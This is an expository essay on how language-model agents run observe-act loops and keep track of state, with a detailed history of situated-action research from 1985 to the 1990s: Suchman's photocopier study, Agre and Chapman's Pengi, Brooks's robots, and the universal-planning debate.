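# Observe-act loops in language-model agents and their roots in situated action

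## How an agent loop works and where its knowledge of the world is kept

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by letting a language model choose actions, such as opening a file, querying a database or clicking a link. Most such agents work in an observe-act loop, in which the agent receives an observation of its environment, chooses an action, and repeats until the task ends. Many agents check the environment repeatedly instead of keeping their own record of its state. A coding agent, for example, may reopen a file it opened ten minutes earlier. This habit resembles situated action, a view from 1980s artificial intelligence research that action takes shape moment by moment in response to present circumstances, and that plans are one aid among others. How far the resemblance goes depends on what text the loop passes to the model at each step and what it leaves out.

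### The parts of the loop

A language model takes a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation. *How coding agents work*, by the software developer Simon Willison, gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". The model handles text as tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of a word. It keeps no memory between requests, so a chat seems continuous only because the software around the model sends the whole conversation again with each new message.

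A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command itself. To make such work possible, a developer gives it a list of tools, which are operations that another program performs on request. The model requests one by producing a tool call, a piece of structured text with the tool's name and the details the tool needs, such as the path of the file to read. In *How tool use works*, Anthropic describes this as a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own" and other code performs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation.

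That other code is the harness, the ordinary program around the model. The harness runs the tool calls, decides which of them need a person's approval, and decides what text the model receives next. That text is the transcript, a running record of instructions, reasoning, actions and observations, which the harness sends to the model at every step. The transcript can't grow forever because each model has a context window, a limit on the text it can take in at one time. Anthropic's documentation compares the window to a "working memory", distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives its size as up to a million tokens, depending on the model. The model's reply also counts toward the limit.

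A short loop joins these parts. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the call, adds the reply and the result to the transcript, and sends the longer transcript to the model. It repeats this until a reply contains no tool call, then gives that reply to the user and stops. Willison estimates that a few dozen lines of code are enough for a simple version, though a good one takes far more. Real harnesses also stop for other reasons, such as reaching a limit on spending or on the number of round trips.

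### A failing test, turn by turn

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* shows the whole cycle through a small repair, in which the user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". A test is a short program that checks whether another program behaves as intended, and auth.ts is a source code file. Anthropic does not specify the fault, so suppose that auth.ts handles logins and that line 42 compares an expiry time in seconds with a clock that counts in milliseconds, which makes every login look as if it expired long ago.

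The repair takes four turns. A turn here is one round trip between the model and its tools, though some engineers use the word for everything between the user's message and the final answer. At each turn the model receives all the text from the earlier turns plus anything new.

| Turn | New text in the transcript | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the working directory, the user's request | A call that runs the tests |
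| 2 | That call and its output: three failures, each a valid login that the code rejected as expired | Calls that read auth.ts and the file of tests |
| 3 | Those calls and the full text of both files, including the faulty line 42 | A call that rewrites line 42, and a call that runs the tests again |
| 4 | Those calls, a confirmation of the edit, and the new output: three passes | A sentence telling the user that the bug is gone, with no tool call |

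The model started without a plan for the repair. It used the failures in the first output to choose which files to read, and the contents of those files to decide on the edit. Turn 3 departs slightly from the strict cycle of one observation and one action, because the model requests the edit and the new test run together, before seeing the result of the edit. Anthropic's harness permits this. It can run read-only calls in parallel, and it runs calls that change something one after another.

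By turn 4 the transcript contains three failures, three passes, and both the old line 42 and its replacement, because the harness has removed nothing. Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the same practice in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a tool call, Codex adds the model's reasoning (partly encrypted), the call and its output to the end of the text, so the old text is an exact prefix of the new.

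Appending to an agent's transcript costs less than editing it. Each request repeats everything before it, so if the opening text takes 5,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, the fiftieth request carries 5,000 + 49 × 2,000 = 103,000 tokens, and the fifty requests together carry 2.7 million. Providers reduce this expense by reusing earlier computation, but only for the text before the first change. A harness that corrected an old entry would lose the saving from that point on. So when the working directory changes in the middle of a conversation, Codex leaves the earlier message alone and appends a new one. The transcript therefore holds statements made at different times, some of them stale (true when observed, but no longer true), and the model has to work out from their order which ones still hold.

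### Three places for the present state

At turn 4, then, what line 42 looks like now could come from any of three sources.

The environment holds the current version of auth.ts, so the agent can read the file again and get an answer that is correct at that moment, whatever has changed since it last looked. Each rereading takes a tool call and some space in the context window. Textbooks have long treated looking as an action in its own right. Russell and Norvig call it information gathering in their chapter *Intelligent Agents*, and their example is a pedestrian who looks both ways before crossing a road. The environment can also hold far more than a transcript. The state of a company's digital workspace may include millions of files, along with service settings and system logs, and *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) treats writing all of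 that into a model's context as generally infeasible. Most of it has to stay in the environment until the agent needs it.

An agent cannot learn everything by looking, though. A tool returns only what it was built to return, and some facts are not recorded where the agent can read them. For example, the text of auth.ts does not show whether anyone has run the tests since the last edit.

The transcript holds the file as the agent read it at turn 2 and the edit it made at turn 3. The model can use both without a tool call because the text is already in its context. But the transcript can go out of date. If a colleague had changed auth.ts between turns 2 and 3, the model would have based its edit on a version that no longer existed. To address this, the harness in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a note to the conversation when a file the agent read earlier changes on disk, according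 to the company's *How Claude Code works*. Switching to another branch of the project causes the same problem, since the files change while the conversation history stays the same.

A state record holds what the agent has written down as true now. For the repair, it might be the single line "expiry bug in auth.ts fixed, 3 of 3 tests pass". That task is too short to need one, but agents do keep similar records on longer tasks. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that keep a to-do list or a NOTES.md file outside the context window and read it back later. Codex gives its model a tool for updating a written plan, which serves part of the same purpose because the ticked-off steps show how far the work has got.

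An agent adds new entries to a transcript but replaces old ones in a record, so when "3 tests fail" changes to "3 tests pass", the record keeps only the latest entry. This makes a record short and easy to read, but the agent is responsible for keeping it right. Wooldridge's chapter, also called *Intelligent Agents*, gives the example of a database that may state that valve 221 is open when the valve is closed, because a sensor was faulty, the reasoning went wrong or the information is out of date. An agent that acts on the database alone cannot discover the error.

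The three places overlap in practice. NOTES.md is a file on disk, so physically it sits in the environment, and its contents enter the transcript whenever the agent reads it. What makes it a state record is that it contains the agent's own claims about the rest of the environment. The end of a session shows the difference most clearly. Each new Claude Code session opens with a fresh context window and without the earlier conversation. The files survive, and so do any notes, but the model no longer receives the old transcript. (The harness does save every message, tool call and result to a log file on the user's machine, which is a resource for people more than for the model.)

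The model also has general knowledge from its training, for instance about how clocks in programming languages count time. That knowledge helps it recognise the fault in line 42, but does not include what the line currently contains.

### Three decision rules

To each of these places corresponds a rule for choosing actions. Write oₜ for the observation that the agent receives at step t, and aₜ for the action that it then takes. The letter π, the usual symbol for a policy, stands for whatever turns the available information into an action. The rules are:

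- from the latest observation: aₜ = π(oₜ)
- from the whole history: aₜ = π(hₜ), where hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)
- from a state estimate: aₜ = π(bₜ), where bₜ = u(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In the last rule, bₜ is the agent's current estimate of the state, and u is a procedure that updates the previous estimate using the last action and the new observation. The estimate may be a few lines of text or a belief state in the strict sense, which is a probability distribution over the possible current states. With a language model, π is usually stochastic because the model samples its reply, so the same input can lead to different actions.

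Under the latest-observation rule, the repair would go wrong by turn 3, when the model would receive the text of the two files but not the failures that led it to read them. It would not receive the user's request either, unless the harness repeated the request at every step. A deeper problem is that different situations can produce the same observation. Wooldridge's example is a thermostat that registers only "too cold" or "OK" and so cannot distinguish situations that differ only in some other respect. Similarly, reading auth.ts returns the same text whether or not the tests have run since the edit, so an agent that chose from that text alone would have to do the same thing in both cases. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) concludes more generally that when an agent observes only part of its environment, the best policy has to use either the full history or an equivalent belief state.

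Language-model agents normally use their full history, and *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard design, with the history encoded as a growing prompt. A looping agent is reactive in the loose sense that it picks each step after seeing the result of the last, rather than following a fixed sequence. It is not "purely reactive" in Wooldridge's sense, because he reserves that term for agents that decide "with no reference at all to the past". A looping agent may look at a file again, but it reads the new copy alongside the old copy, the error messages and its own earlier reasoning.

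In principle, keeping a separate state record adds no power to an agent. Wooldridge observes that for every agent with an internal state there is a history-based agent that behaves identically. An agent with the full history could work out the record again at each step. The concern is how language models use a long history in practice. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, grant that the history contains everything a belief state would. But the model receives one particular rendering of the history as text, and a different rendering can lead to a different action even when both imply exactly the same present state. If the agent in the example had read the test file before auth.ts instead of after it, the environment would be the same, but the text would differ and the next step might too. Chattopadhayay and Halder add that written reasoning and scratchpads do not change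 this, because such notes only lengthen or rearrange the text.

That last point holds as long as the notes sit beside the history, but the rule changes when notes replace the history. *ABBEL* (2025) calls the model twice at each step, once to rewrite a short statement of what it currently believes and once to choose an action from that statement without the full history. Ordinary coding agents do something similar when the context window fills up. The harness replaces the long transcript with a summary, a step called compaction, and Claude Code continues from the summary plus the five files it accessed most recently. The agent then works partly from a state estimate and partly from a history that starts again from the summary. Many agents in use combine the two in this way, so it is useful to ask how much an agent relies on each source at a given step.

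The choice bears on four properties:

- Robustness: whether the agent still succeeds when an action fails or something else changes the environment.
- Coherence over long tasks: whether the two-hundredth step still serves the goal and respects the decisions of the second.
- Predictability: whether a person can tell beforehand what the agent will do.
- Auditability: whether a person can establish afterwards what the agent did, and on what information.

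## Situated action, 1985 to 1991: Suchman, Agre and Chapman, Brooks

In the early 1980s most artificial intelligence researchers expected an agent to work out a plan and then carry it out. Agre's *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988) traces this view to a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who called a plan "essentially the same as a program for a computer". Such an agent needs an internal description of the world good enough to plan with, and it looks at the world again mainly to check that nothing has gone wrong. Between 1985 and 1991 an anthropologist at Xerox, and two graduate students and a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that this view gives too much weight to the plan and too little to the present situation. Their arguments started from a photocopier, a video game and a series of small robots,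 respectively.

### A photocopier with a plan for its user

Lucy Suchman arrived at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in 1979 as a doctoral student in anthropology. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she recalls that Xerox advertised one of its large photocopiers with the promise that a user need only press a green button, while customers complained that the machine was "too complicated". She persuaded her colleagues to install one at the centre and filmed scientists and engineers who worked there trying to use it. They got stuck too. She concluded that the trouble came from unfamiliarity with the machine and had little to do with technical skill.

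Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, examined what happened when people used a computerised help system that some of her colleagues were building to coach people through copying jobs. The system first displayed questions about whether the original was bound, whether the copies should be two-sided, and how many the user wanted. A program used the answers to choose a procedure and displayed its instructions one screen at a time. The last instruction on each screen was for an action the copier could detect, such as closing a cover, which brought up the next screen. The designers assumed that anyone who followed the instructions was carrying out the program's plan, so they treated each detected action as a sign of the user's progress through it.

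Suchman filmed first-time users of the copier, often in pairs, because two people working together have to tell each other what they think is going on. She set out each recording in four columns: what the users said and did that the copier could not detect, the actions it could detect, what the copier displayed or did, and the designers' reason for that response. Most of what helped her understand the users' behaviour fell in the first column. The copier detected choices on the display, covers opening and closing, and paper in the automatic feeder. It could not detect the users' talk, what they pointed at, the print on the page, or even whether a document was lying on the glass.

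The program chose which step to display from the copier's present state, though, rather than following a fixed order. Each time that state changed, the program started from the last step and worked backwards to find the first unfinished one, which it displayed. It kept no history of what the user had done. This worked well for one pair who decided to repeat a job with the images reduced. Their document was still on the glass and the cover was still closed, so the program skipped three instructions and went straight to the start button. One of the users had predicted that the button would appear, and neither remarked on the missing steps.

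The same method later failed for the same pair. To make two-sided copies of a bound original, a user first had to copy it onto loose sheets, which then went through the automatic feeder. The pair had done this, but the pages of the finished copies were in the wrong order, and they wanted to repeat only the final stage. Because their job description still listed the original as bound, the program displayed the instructions for setting up a bound original again. One of them opened and shut part of the machine, hoping that "it'll think we're done", but that failed too. They got past the instructions only by returning to the first screen and changing the answer about binding to "no". Suchman observes that their situation was available "only through a history of which the system has no record". The sensors gave the same readings whether or not the loose sheets existed. Any agent that chooses its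 actions from its latest observation alone has this weakness.

In another recording, a user wanted four copies of a multi-page document. On older copiers she would have laid the pages on the glass one at a time, and here she put only the first page in the feeder, although the on-screen instruction was to load them all. The sensor detected a document, the copier printed four copies of page one, and the display showed that the copies were finished. "So it made four of the first?" she asked, and nothing on the screen indicated otherwise. She took out page one and put in page two. The sensors detected only that the feeder was full again, so the program displayed its instruction to remove the original. She took this as approval of what she had just done. The job then stalled, with the user expecting the copier to print and the program unable to continue until the feeder was empty.

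Suchman acknowledges in a footnote that a designer could fix this case by testing whether the feeder held more than one sheet. She answers that an observer learns what the user means from what the user says, and that a test is a substitute for hearing it. A designer must also foresee each mistake to write a test for it. Still, the objection limits what the recordings prove, because some of the trouble came from missing sensors, which a plan-based machine could in principle have had.

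Users applied the habits of conversation to the copier, a difficulty that more sensors would not have removed. They took a new instruction as a sign that they had done the last one correctly, and a long silence as a sign that they had not. Repeated instructions confused them most. Several pairs mistook a large hinged unit for the "document cover" inside it and shut the whole unit. This returned the copier to its starting condition, so the program again displayed the instruction to open the unit. One pair at first accepted this as the next step, although one of them admitted, "I just banged it down". People usually rephrase when they see that a listener has misunderstood, so a word-for-word repeat did not look like a correction.

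### What Suchman concluded about plans

Suchman's main claim is about people. She uses the copier to test a common assumption that its designers had built into it, that people act purposefully by carrying out a plan in their heads. She proposes situated action instead, and argues that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". A plan made beforehand has to be vague because the actor cannot foresee the details, and an account given afterwards leaves out the improvisation that made the action work.

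Suchman compares a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the land's detail, including where to step, and still be useful because the traveller can see the land in front of her. Suchman opens the report with an example from the anthropologist Gerald Berreman, who was summarising work by Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and works to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that all action, however carefully planned, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's.

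Suchman's evidence is stronger for her claim about instructions than for her wider claim about all human action. Her recordings show in detail that following an instruction takes work that the instruction does not contain, such as finding out which object "document cover" refers to. The recordings are of newcomers learning one machine, and she describes the method as a kind of uncontrolled experimentation. She later called the sessions exercises in following instructions, as distinct from ordinary office work. The wider claim rests mostly on ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies the everyday methods by which people make sense of each other's conduct. A reader could accept her diagnosis of the copier and still think that some people, such as a pilot working through a checklist, follow a plan quite closely.

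### Pengi, a player without a plan

Philip Agre and David Chapman, graduate students at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, credit Suchman with introducing them to ethnomethodology. They wanted to know how much organised behaviour a machine could produce without a plan. They tested this with Pengi, a program that played the commercial video game Pengo. The player controls a penguin on a board of ice cubes and has to avoid or kill the bees that hunt it. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until something stops it, killing any bee it hits.

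Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, describe three parts of Pengi: a visual system that picks out features of the scene, a simple motor system that moves the penguin, and between them a central system made entirely of combinational logic. The output of combinational logic depends only on its present input, so the central system stores nothing from one moment to the next. Pengi therefore comes close to the rule of acting on the latest observation, though it did have a little memory because the visual system could keep markers on the objects it was tracking.

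In their 1987 paper introducing Pengi, Agre and Chapman used simple rules to explain how organised behaviour could arise. If one rule makes the penguin run when a bee is chasing it and another makes it kick an ice cube that blocks its way, a penguin chased along a passage with several cubes in it will run until it meets a cube, kick the cube, and run again.

| Moment | What the visual system registers | Rule that applies | Action |
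|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bee behind, a clear way ahead | Run when chased | Run |
| 2 | A bee behind, an ice cube in the way | Kick when blocked | Kick, and the cube slides off |
| 3 | A bee behind, a clear way ahead | Run when chased | Run |
| 4 | A bee behind, another cube in the way | Kick when blocked | Kick |
| 5 | The bee has turned away | Neither | Whatever else the scene suggests |

The two rules produce a steady pattern of running and kicking that an observer might mistake for a procedure for escaping down blocked passages, though neither rule specifies a sequence or refers to the other. The pattern depends on the layout of the passage as much as on the rules, because the same rules would produce one long run in an empty passage. The program also needs no instruction for stopping, because the conditions that produced the pattern no longer hold when the bee leaves.

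Agre and Chapman call such recurring patterns of interaction "routines". They thought up many of them in advance, as scenarios to guide Pengi's wiring. But they also report that Pengi dropped routines when something went wrong, took up new ones when a chance appeared, and combined them in useful ways they had not anticipated.

A harder example shows how far looking can replace planning. A bee is out of reach because no ice cube lies in line with it. The penguin could kick one cube to the right so that it stops against another, in line with the bee, then walk round and kick it at the bee. A planner would write this as four steps: go to the left side of the cube, kick it, go to the top of it, kick it. Whatever carried out the steps would have to keep checking for many things that might spoil them, including the bee wandering off or another bee disturbing the cubes.

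Pengi may make the same four moves without representing them as a sequence. Its visual system can detect when one cube would stop against another, which sends the penguin to make the first kick. When the visual system detects that the cube is in line with the bee, the penguin goes over and kicks it. Agre and Chapman explain that a plan-follower would make this final kick because its counter had reached step four, whereas Pengi makes it because the kick is now likely to kill the bee. If the bee moved away after the first kick, Pengi would have no remaining steps to cancel.

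Pengi does not act on blind reflex, since its visual routines look for arrangements that predict what will happen next. Agre and Chapman complain in a footnote that a colleague wrongly attributed to them the belief that complex activity needs no anticipation. But Pengi has no internal simulation of the board, so it anticipates only as far as it can from the scene in front of it.

### Representation by role

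Most programs of the time named each thing with a fixed symbol. If a program had a symbol BEE-34, it stood for one particular bee for as long as the program ran, and the program had to work out which insect on the screen was number 34. Pengi instead identified things by their role in what it was doing. Its category "the-bee-I-am-chasing" could refer to one bee now and another ten seconds later. Agre and Chapman call this deictic representation, from the linguists' term for words like "here" and "this", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where.

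A rule about the-bee-I-am-chasing applies to every bee that takes the role, so the program does not need to search a list of bees or keep a separate record of each. The representation is also easier to keep current, because the program determines which bee it refers to by looking at the screen. Agre says that objective identity, meaning the tracking of which individual is which, rarely helps an agent of this kind and usually hinders it.

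That judgement suits Pengo, where one bee is as dangerous as another. It is less convincing where individuals matter. A bank clerk who thought only of "the customer I am serving" would have trouble paying money into the right account tomorrow. Agre partly allows for this, accepting that an agent might also use other representations, including natural language with its socially organised notions of identity, but he objects to making identity the foundation.

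Pengi's network was only partly complete in 1988. Agre and Chapman say that it played "a pretty decent game" but regularly did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it for. Their account gives no scores and does not compare Pengi with a planner. They also acknowledge that most human activities are less hectic than Pengo, have more complicated goals and require more remembering. Pengi shows that an agent can pursue goals flexibly without a plan in one fast game where nearly everything relevant is on the screen. The complexity dispute that began in 1989 was about whether the wiring could grow to cover richer tasks.

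### A plan as a program and a plan as a message

Agre and Chapman still see a use for plans. They suggest that Pengi itself might need one if the game got harder, perhaps to explain a tricky situation or to advise on which bees to attack. They object to what they call the plan-as-program view, in which a clever planner writes out the steps and a simple executive carries them out exactly. If something goes wrong, the executive stops and returns control to the planner.

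They give four reasons to doubt it. Chapman had proved that constructing plans is hard, and that it gets harder as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. The world also changes in ways that no planner can predict. A mechanism with no judgement needs every detail spelled out, which nobody can do for a realistic task. Finally, the executive has to connect the words of the plan to actual things. It can't carry out the step "put block A on block B" until something has worked out which objects are A and B.

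The planner can add branches for the troubles it expects, but it cannot list everything that might make the plan not worth following. Agre and Chapman point out that opportunities are harder to test for than obstacles. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen will notice if the kitchen door is closed, but could miss a pen lying on a desk outside the kitchen. An executive that checks only whether the next step is still possible will walk past the pen. Researchers had begun to mix planning with execution, making a new plan whenever the old one broke down. Agre and Chapman compare this to "waiting for your car to hit something before bothering to change direction".

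Their alternative is the plan-as-communication view, in which using a plan resembles following another person's directions in ordinary language. The user interprets the plan in the light of what is in front of them. To test this, they gave three people who did not know the area a single sentence of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway station, about three blocks away, and all three arrived. The directions were to cross Essex Street, which had no sign near that corner, and to go left up "the hill", which worked because only one hill was visible from there. The directions left out a fence that they had to walk around, a parking lot that they might have taken for the turning, and how to cross a road.

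The directions could be this short because the reader could look around and shared much of the writer's knowledge about streets. Agre and Chapman found the same thing in videotapes of people playing arcade games together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left at once. She might carry on to the next doorway, kill a monster on the right first, or even turn right because there was no left turn and her partner had obviously misspoken. In each case both players regarded the instruction as followed, whereas a mechanism that carried out the words literally would have run into a wall.

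Agre and Chapman believe the same holds when people follow their own plans. Their evidence is thin, consisting of one walk with three people and a set of videotapes, all involving instructions from someone else. They had not built a system that could use plans this way, and they call many of the technical questions "as yet ill-defined". Their view demands much more of the agent than the program view does, because interpreting even a short instruction can require any amount of common sense.

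### Brooks and the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks came to a similar position by building robots at MIT. The usual robot sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned a path through the model and then moved, by which time the model could be out of date. In *Intelligence without representation*, which circulated from 1987 and appeared in a journal in 1991, Brooks proposed dividing the machine by activity. Each activity would be a complete layer with its own link from sensors to motors, and the builder would get one layer working in the real world before adding the next. He called this the subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the work of the layers below it.

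His first robot of this type, Allen, had three layers. The lowest used readings from a ring of sonar sensors to keep the robot from hitting things, so it would stand still in the middle of a room and move away when someone walked up to it. The second sent it off in a random direction about every ten seconds. The third looked for distant places that seemed reachable and steered the robot toward them. The lowest layer kept avoiding obstacles while the others ran, so the third could choose destinations without tracking the obstacles' positions.

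Brooks's 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* describes a more ambitious robot, Herbert, which wandered around offices and collected empty drink cans from desks. One part of its control system found a can and drove the robot up to it, but did not notify the arm. The arm's own controller monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person placed a can in the hand, the fingers closed on it and the arm pulled back as though the robot had found the can itself. The sequence of find, stop, reach and grasp came about much as Pengi's run and kick did, with each action changing the world in a way that set off the next.

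Brooks drew his best-known advice from these machines: "It turns out to be better to use the world as its own model." He argued in 1990 that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, but the robot must sense it "appropriately and often enough". Herbert needed no message from its wheels to its arm because stopped wheels were a reliable and easily sensed sign that a can was within reach. More frequent sensing does not help where no such sign exists.

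His claim in the 1991 paper was also narrower than the slogan suggests. He concluded only that explicit models of the world get in the way at very simple levels of intelligence. He called the broader idea, that representation is the wrong basis for building most of an intelligent system, a hypothesis. He placed his robots nearer to simple insects than to bacteria, and set insect-level intelligence as the goal for the next two years. He left open how many layers a designer could add before their interactions became unmanageable, and how complex behaviour could become without a central representation. His evidence was that the robots ran in ordinary offices, among moving people, until their batteries went flat. This is good evidence of robustness, but the tasks required little memory and few long sequences of dependent decisions.

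The robots did keep some internal state. Brooks built each layer from small machines with a few possible states each, along with a register or two for numbers, and timers. When Allen's third layer had chosen a distant place to visit, it stopped the random wandering so that its observation would remain valid. Since obstacle avoidance might push the robot off its heading, another component estimated the robot's actual path from its movements, and the layer used this estimate to steer back towards the goal. A later robot, Toto, by his student Maja Matarić, even built a map of landmarks, though it held the map as a network of active components rather than as a data structure that a central planner consulted. Brooks did, however, reject a single general-purpose model through which all sensing and action had to pass.

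### Common ground and differences

These lines of work were separate, but the researchers knew of one another. Agre and Chapman thanked both Suchman and Brooks, and Brooks read drafts of Agre's thesis and represented his committee at MIT. The philosopher Martin Heidegger had influenced Agre and Chapman. In his 1991 paper, Brooks noted a resemblance between their work and his robots, but said his own approach rested purely on engineering considerations.

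All of them held that behaviour can be orderly without a stored description of it. The order can arise from the interaction between an agent and its surroundings, as when a can-collecting robot's wheels stop and this triggers its next action. They also agreed that an agent that can look again does not need to write everything down beforehand. Agre based this on his view that the everyday world is "fundamentally benign" because people have arranged it to suit their activities. An agent could rely much less on looking in a place arranged to mislead it.

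They disagreed most about what else an agent needs. Brooks wanted to see how far a machine could go without central models, and his early robots used no language or plans in the ordinary sense. Agre and Chapman reintroduced plans as messages for the agent to interpret, which required an ability that no program had in 1988 and that language models now have to some degree. Agre's thesis also describes a second program that continually reconsidered what to do but stored the reasons for its earlier decisions so that it did not have to work them out again.

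Suchman was studying people, not proposing a design for robots. Her subjects shared a language, remembered the last ten minutes and could ask a partner, and she thought they made sense of their situation together. By that standard, checking the present state before each step is not enough to make an agent situated in her full sense. The copier's program made such checks but still displayed instructions for two people to repeat a job they had already done.

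## Objections and the first software agents, 1989 to 1997

In the winter 1989 issue of *AI Magazine*, three researchers debated whether more wiring would let an agent like Pengi handle more complex tasks.

### A stored response for every situation

In *Universal Planning*, Matthew Ginsberg attacked the "universal plan", a design that Marcel Schoppers had proposed in 1987. The designer works out beforehand what the agent should do in every possible situation and stores the answers. The agent then reads its sensors, looks up its situation and acts at once. Ginsberg defines a universal plan as any function from the set of possible situations to the set of basic actions. This is the latest-observation rule with every response worked out in advance, and the permitted actions do not include stopping to think.

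Ginsberg's objection concerns the table's size. An agent with n yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations if any combination of readings can occur. That is 1,024 situations with 10 sensors, 1,048,576 with 20, and more than a billion with 30. Ginsberg also counts circuits, because Pengi's central system was a circuit and a designer might hope to compress the table into a small one.

An agent with a possible actions has 2ᵃ choices in each situation, because it can take any combination of them at once. The number of universal plans is therefore 2ᵃ multiplied by itself 2ⁿ times. Specifying a circuit of g two-input gates means choosing one of 16 types for each gate and one of g + n signals for each of 2g + a connections, so there are at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits. Each circuit carries out only one plan, and there are far fewer small circuits than plans, so Ginsberg concludes that a typical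 plan needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates. For an agent with only one possible action, his formula gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 20 million for 30.

Ginsberg doubts that the useful plans are among those much smaller than the typical one. One of his examples is stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks allow more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for this task, but he had added sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Ginsberg finds the success unsurprising because those sensors already supplied most of the solution.

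Ginsberg also reuses Schoppers's example of a baby who keeps knocking over the blocks that an agent is trying to stack. A stored response would send the agent back to replace the first block every time the baby moved it. Ginsberg says he would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice would depend on many details, including whose baby it was.

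Ginsberg's conclusion is narrower than his subtitle, "An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea". He argues that no agent can practically store a response to every situation it might meet. He does not object to preparing for all the reasonably likely situations, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones". But when something unlikely happens, an agent prepared this way must either make a new plan or stay within the limits its designers built in. He also grants that an incomplete set of responses suits a video game, where a quick reaction matters more than further thought.

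Schoppers (1989) answered in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* that storing responses trades memory for time, and that he was willing to use more memory. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations. He thought that he, Chapman and Schoppers all accepted the distinction.

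### Chapman's 152 gates

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, argued that Ginsberg's count would also show that vision is impossible, because it applies to arbitrary functions, and the circuit for an arbitrary function of an image grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because most conceivable images never occur and the rest have regularities that a program can exploit. A computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, and Ginsberg himself relies on regularity when he defends planning partly on the ground that the environment behaves predictably.

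Chapman also replies that Pengi's visual markers give it some state, so unlike a universal plan, it can respond differently to identical sensor readings. He cites John Tsotsos's result that a small amount of state can reduce the circuitry needed for vision from exponential to linear in the number of pixels.

He wrote a program called Blockhead in a day to show how this works on Ginsberg's own problem. Blockhead copies any stack of lettered blocks that it can see, in four steps:

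1. It puts a marker on any block and moves the marker down to the table, up onto the bottom block, and then to the right from stack to stack until there are no more. The marker is now at the bottom of the rightmost stack, which is the one to copy.
2. It reads the letter there, finds a block with the same letter, and puts a second marker on it.
3. It moves a third marker up to the top of whatever is resting on that block. If the second and third markers are in different places, it moves the top block to the table and checks again.
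4. When the block is clear, it puts the block on the new stack, moves the first marker up by one, and repeats the process from step 2. It stops when the first marker is over empty space.

Blockhead's central circuit has 152 gates. Chapman ran it on 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! (about 10⁵⁶) ways, and he states that it acts correctly in all of them. Blockhead does not identify the arrangement. To uncover a block, it must move whatever is on top, and it does not record what that is because it makes no difference.

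Ginsberg's arithmetic is still correct for a table covering every combination of readings, but Blockhead does not need such a table. It takes several looks in turn and uses its markers to keep track of what it found, whereas Ginsberg assumed that a single set of readings would determine the action. But Blockhead depends on a capable visual system. Chapman acknowledges that this system read the positions of the simulated blocks directly from the program's data, and that people may not be able to find a letter in a single basic step of vision, as Blockhead does. The stacking task also divides easily into small local checks. Ginsberg's main examples, the baby and a chess combination, are harder to divide, and Chapman does not attempt them. He concedes that Pengi works in only one domain, does not improve with practice and fails to notice some kinds of new situation.

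A later mathematical result supports part of each side's case. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom proved that some planning problems have no universal plan that is compact, quick to consult, and certain to reach any reachable goal. The proof assumes, as complexity theorists widely believe, that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly difficult classes of problem, does not collapse to one of its lower levels. But Jonsson and Backstrom expect many particular problems to have small, fast plans, which is close to Chapman's point about structure. They note that Bart Selman had briefly studied universal plans with internal state, and they describe his results as not encouraging.

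The difficulty disappears if the designer gives up either compactness or speed. A designer who gives up compactness can use an enormous decision tree that the agent searches quickly. A designer who gives up speed can use a small program that, at every step, works out the shortest plan from the present state, takes its first action and discards the rest. The plan has to be the shortest one, and Jonsson and Backstrom show why with a tiny example. An agent wants to make p true, and it can do so at once. It can also switch another fact, q, on or off. Suppose that its planner produces valid but wasteful plans:

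- when q is on: switch q off, then make p true;
- when q is off: switch q on, then make p true.

Each plan would succeed if the agent finished it. But an agent that takes only the first action and then plans again will switch q off and on forever and never reach p, even though every decision is reasonable given what it can see. An agent that replans after every observation needs some protection against this, such as a memory of what it was doing.

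### Vera and Simon: situated systems as symbol systems

Agre, Chapman and Brooks had presented their systems as a break with the kind of artificial intelligence Herbert Simon had helped to found. Vera and Simon's *Situated Action* (1993) denied this. Simon and Allen Newell had long held that intelligence depends on a physical symbol system. Such a system has a memory for patterns that stand for things. Its processes turn sensory input into patterns, modify them and turn some of them into movement. The patterns need not be words, and the system need not be conscious of them.

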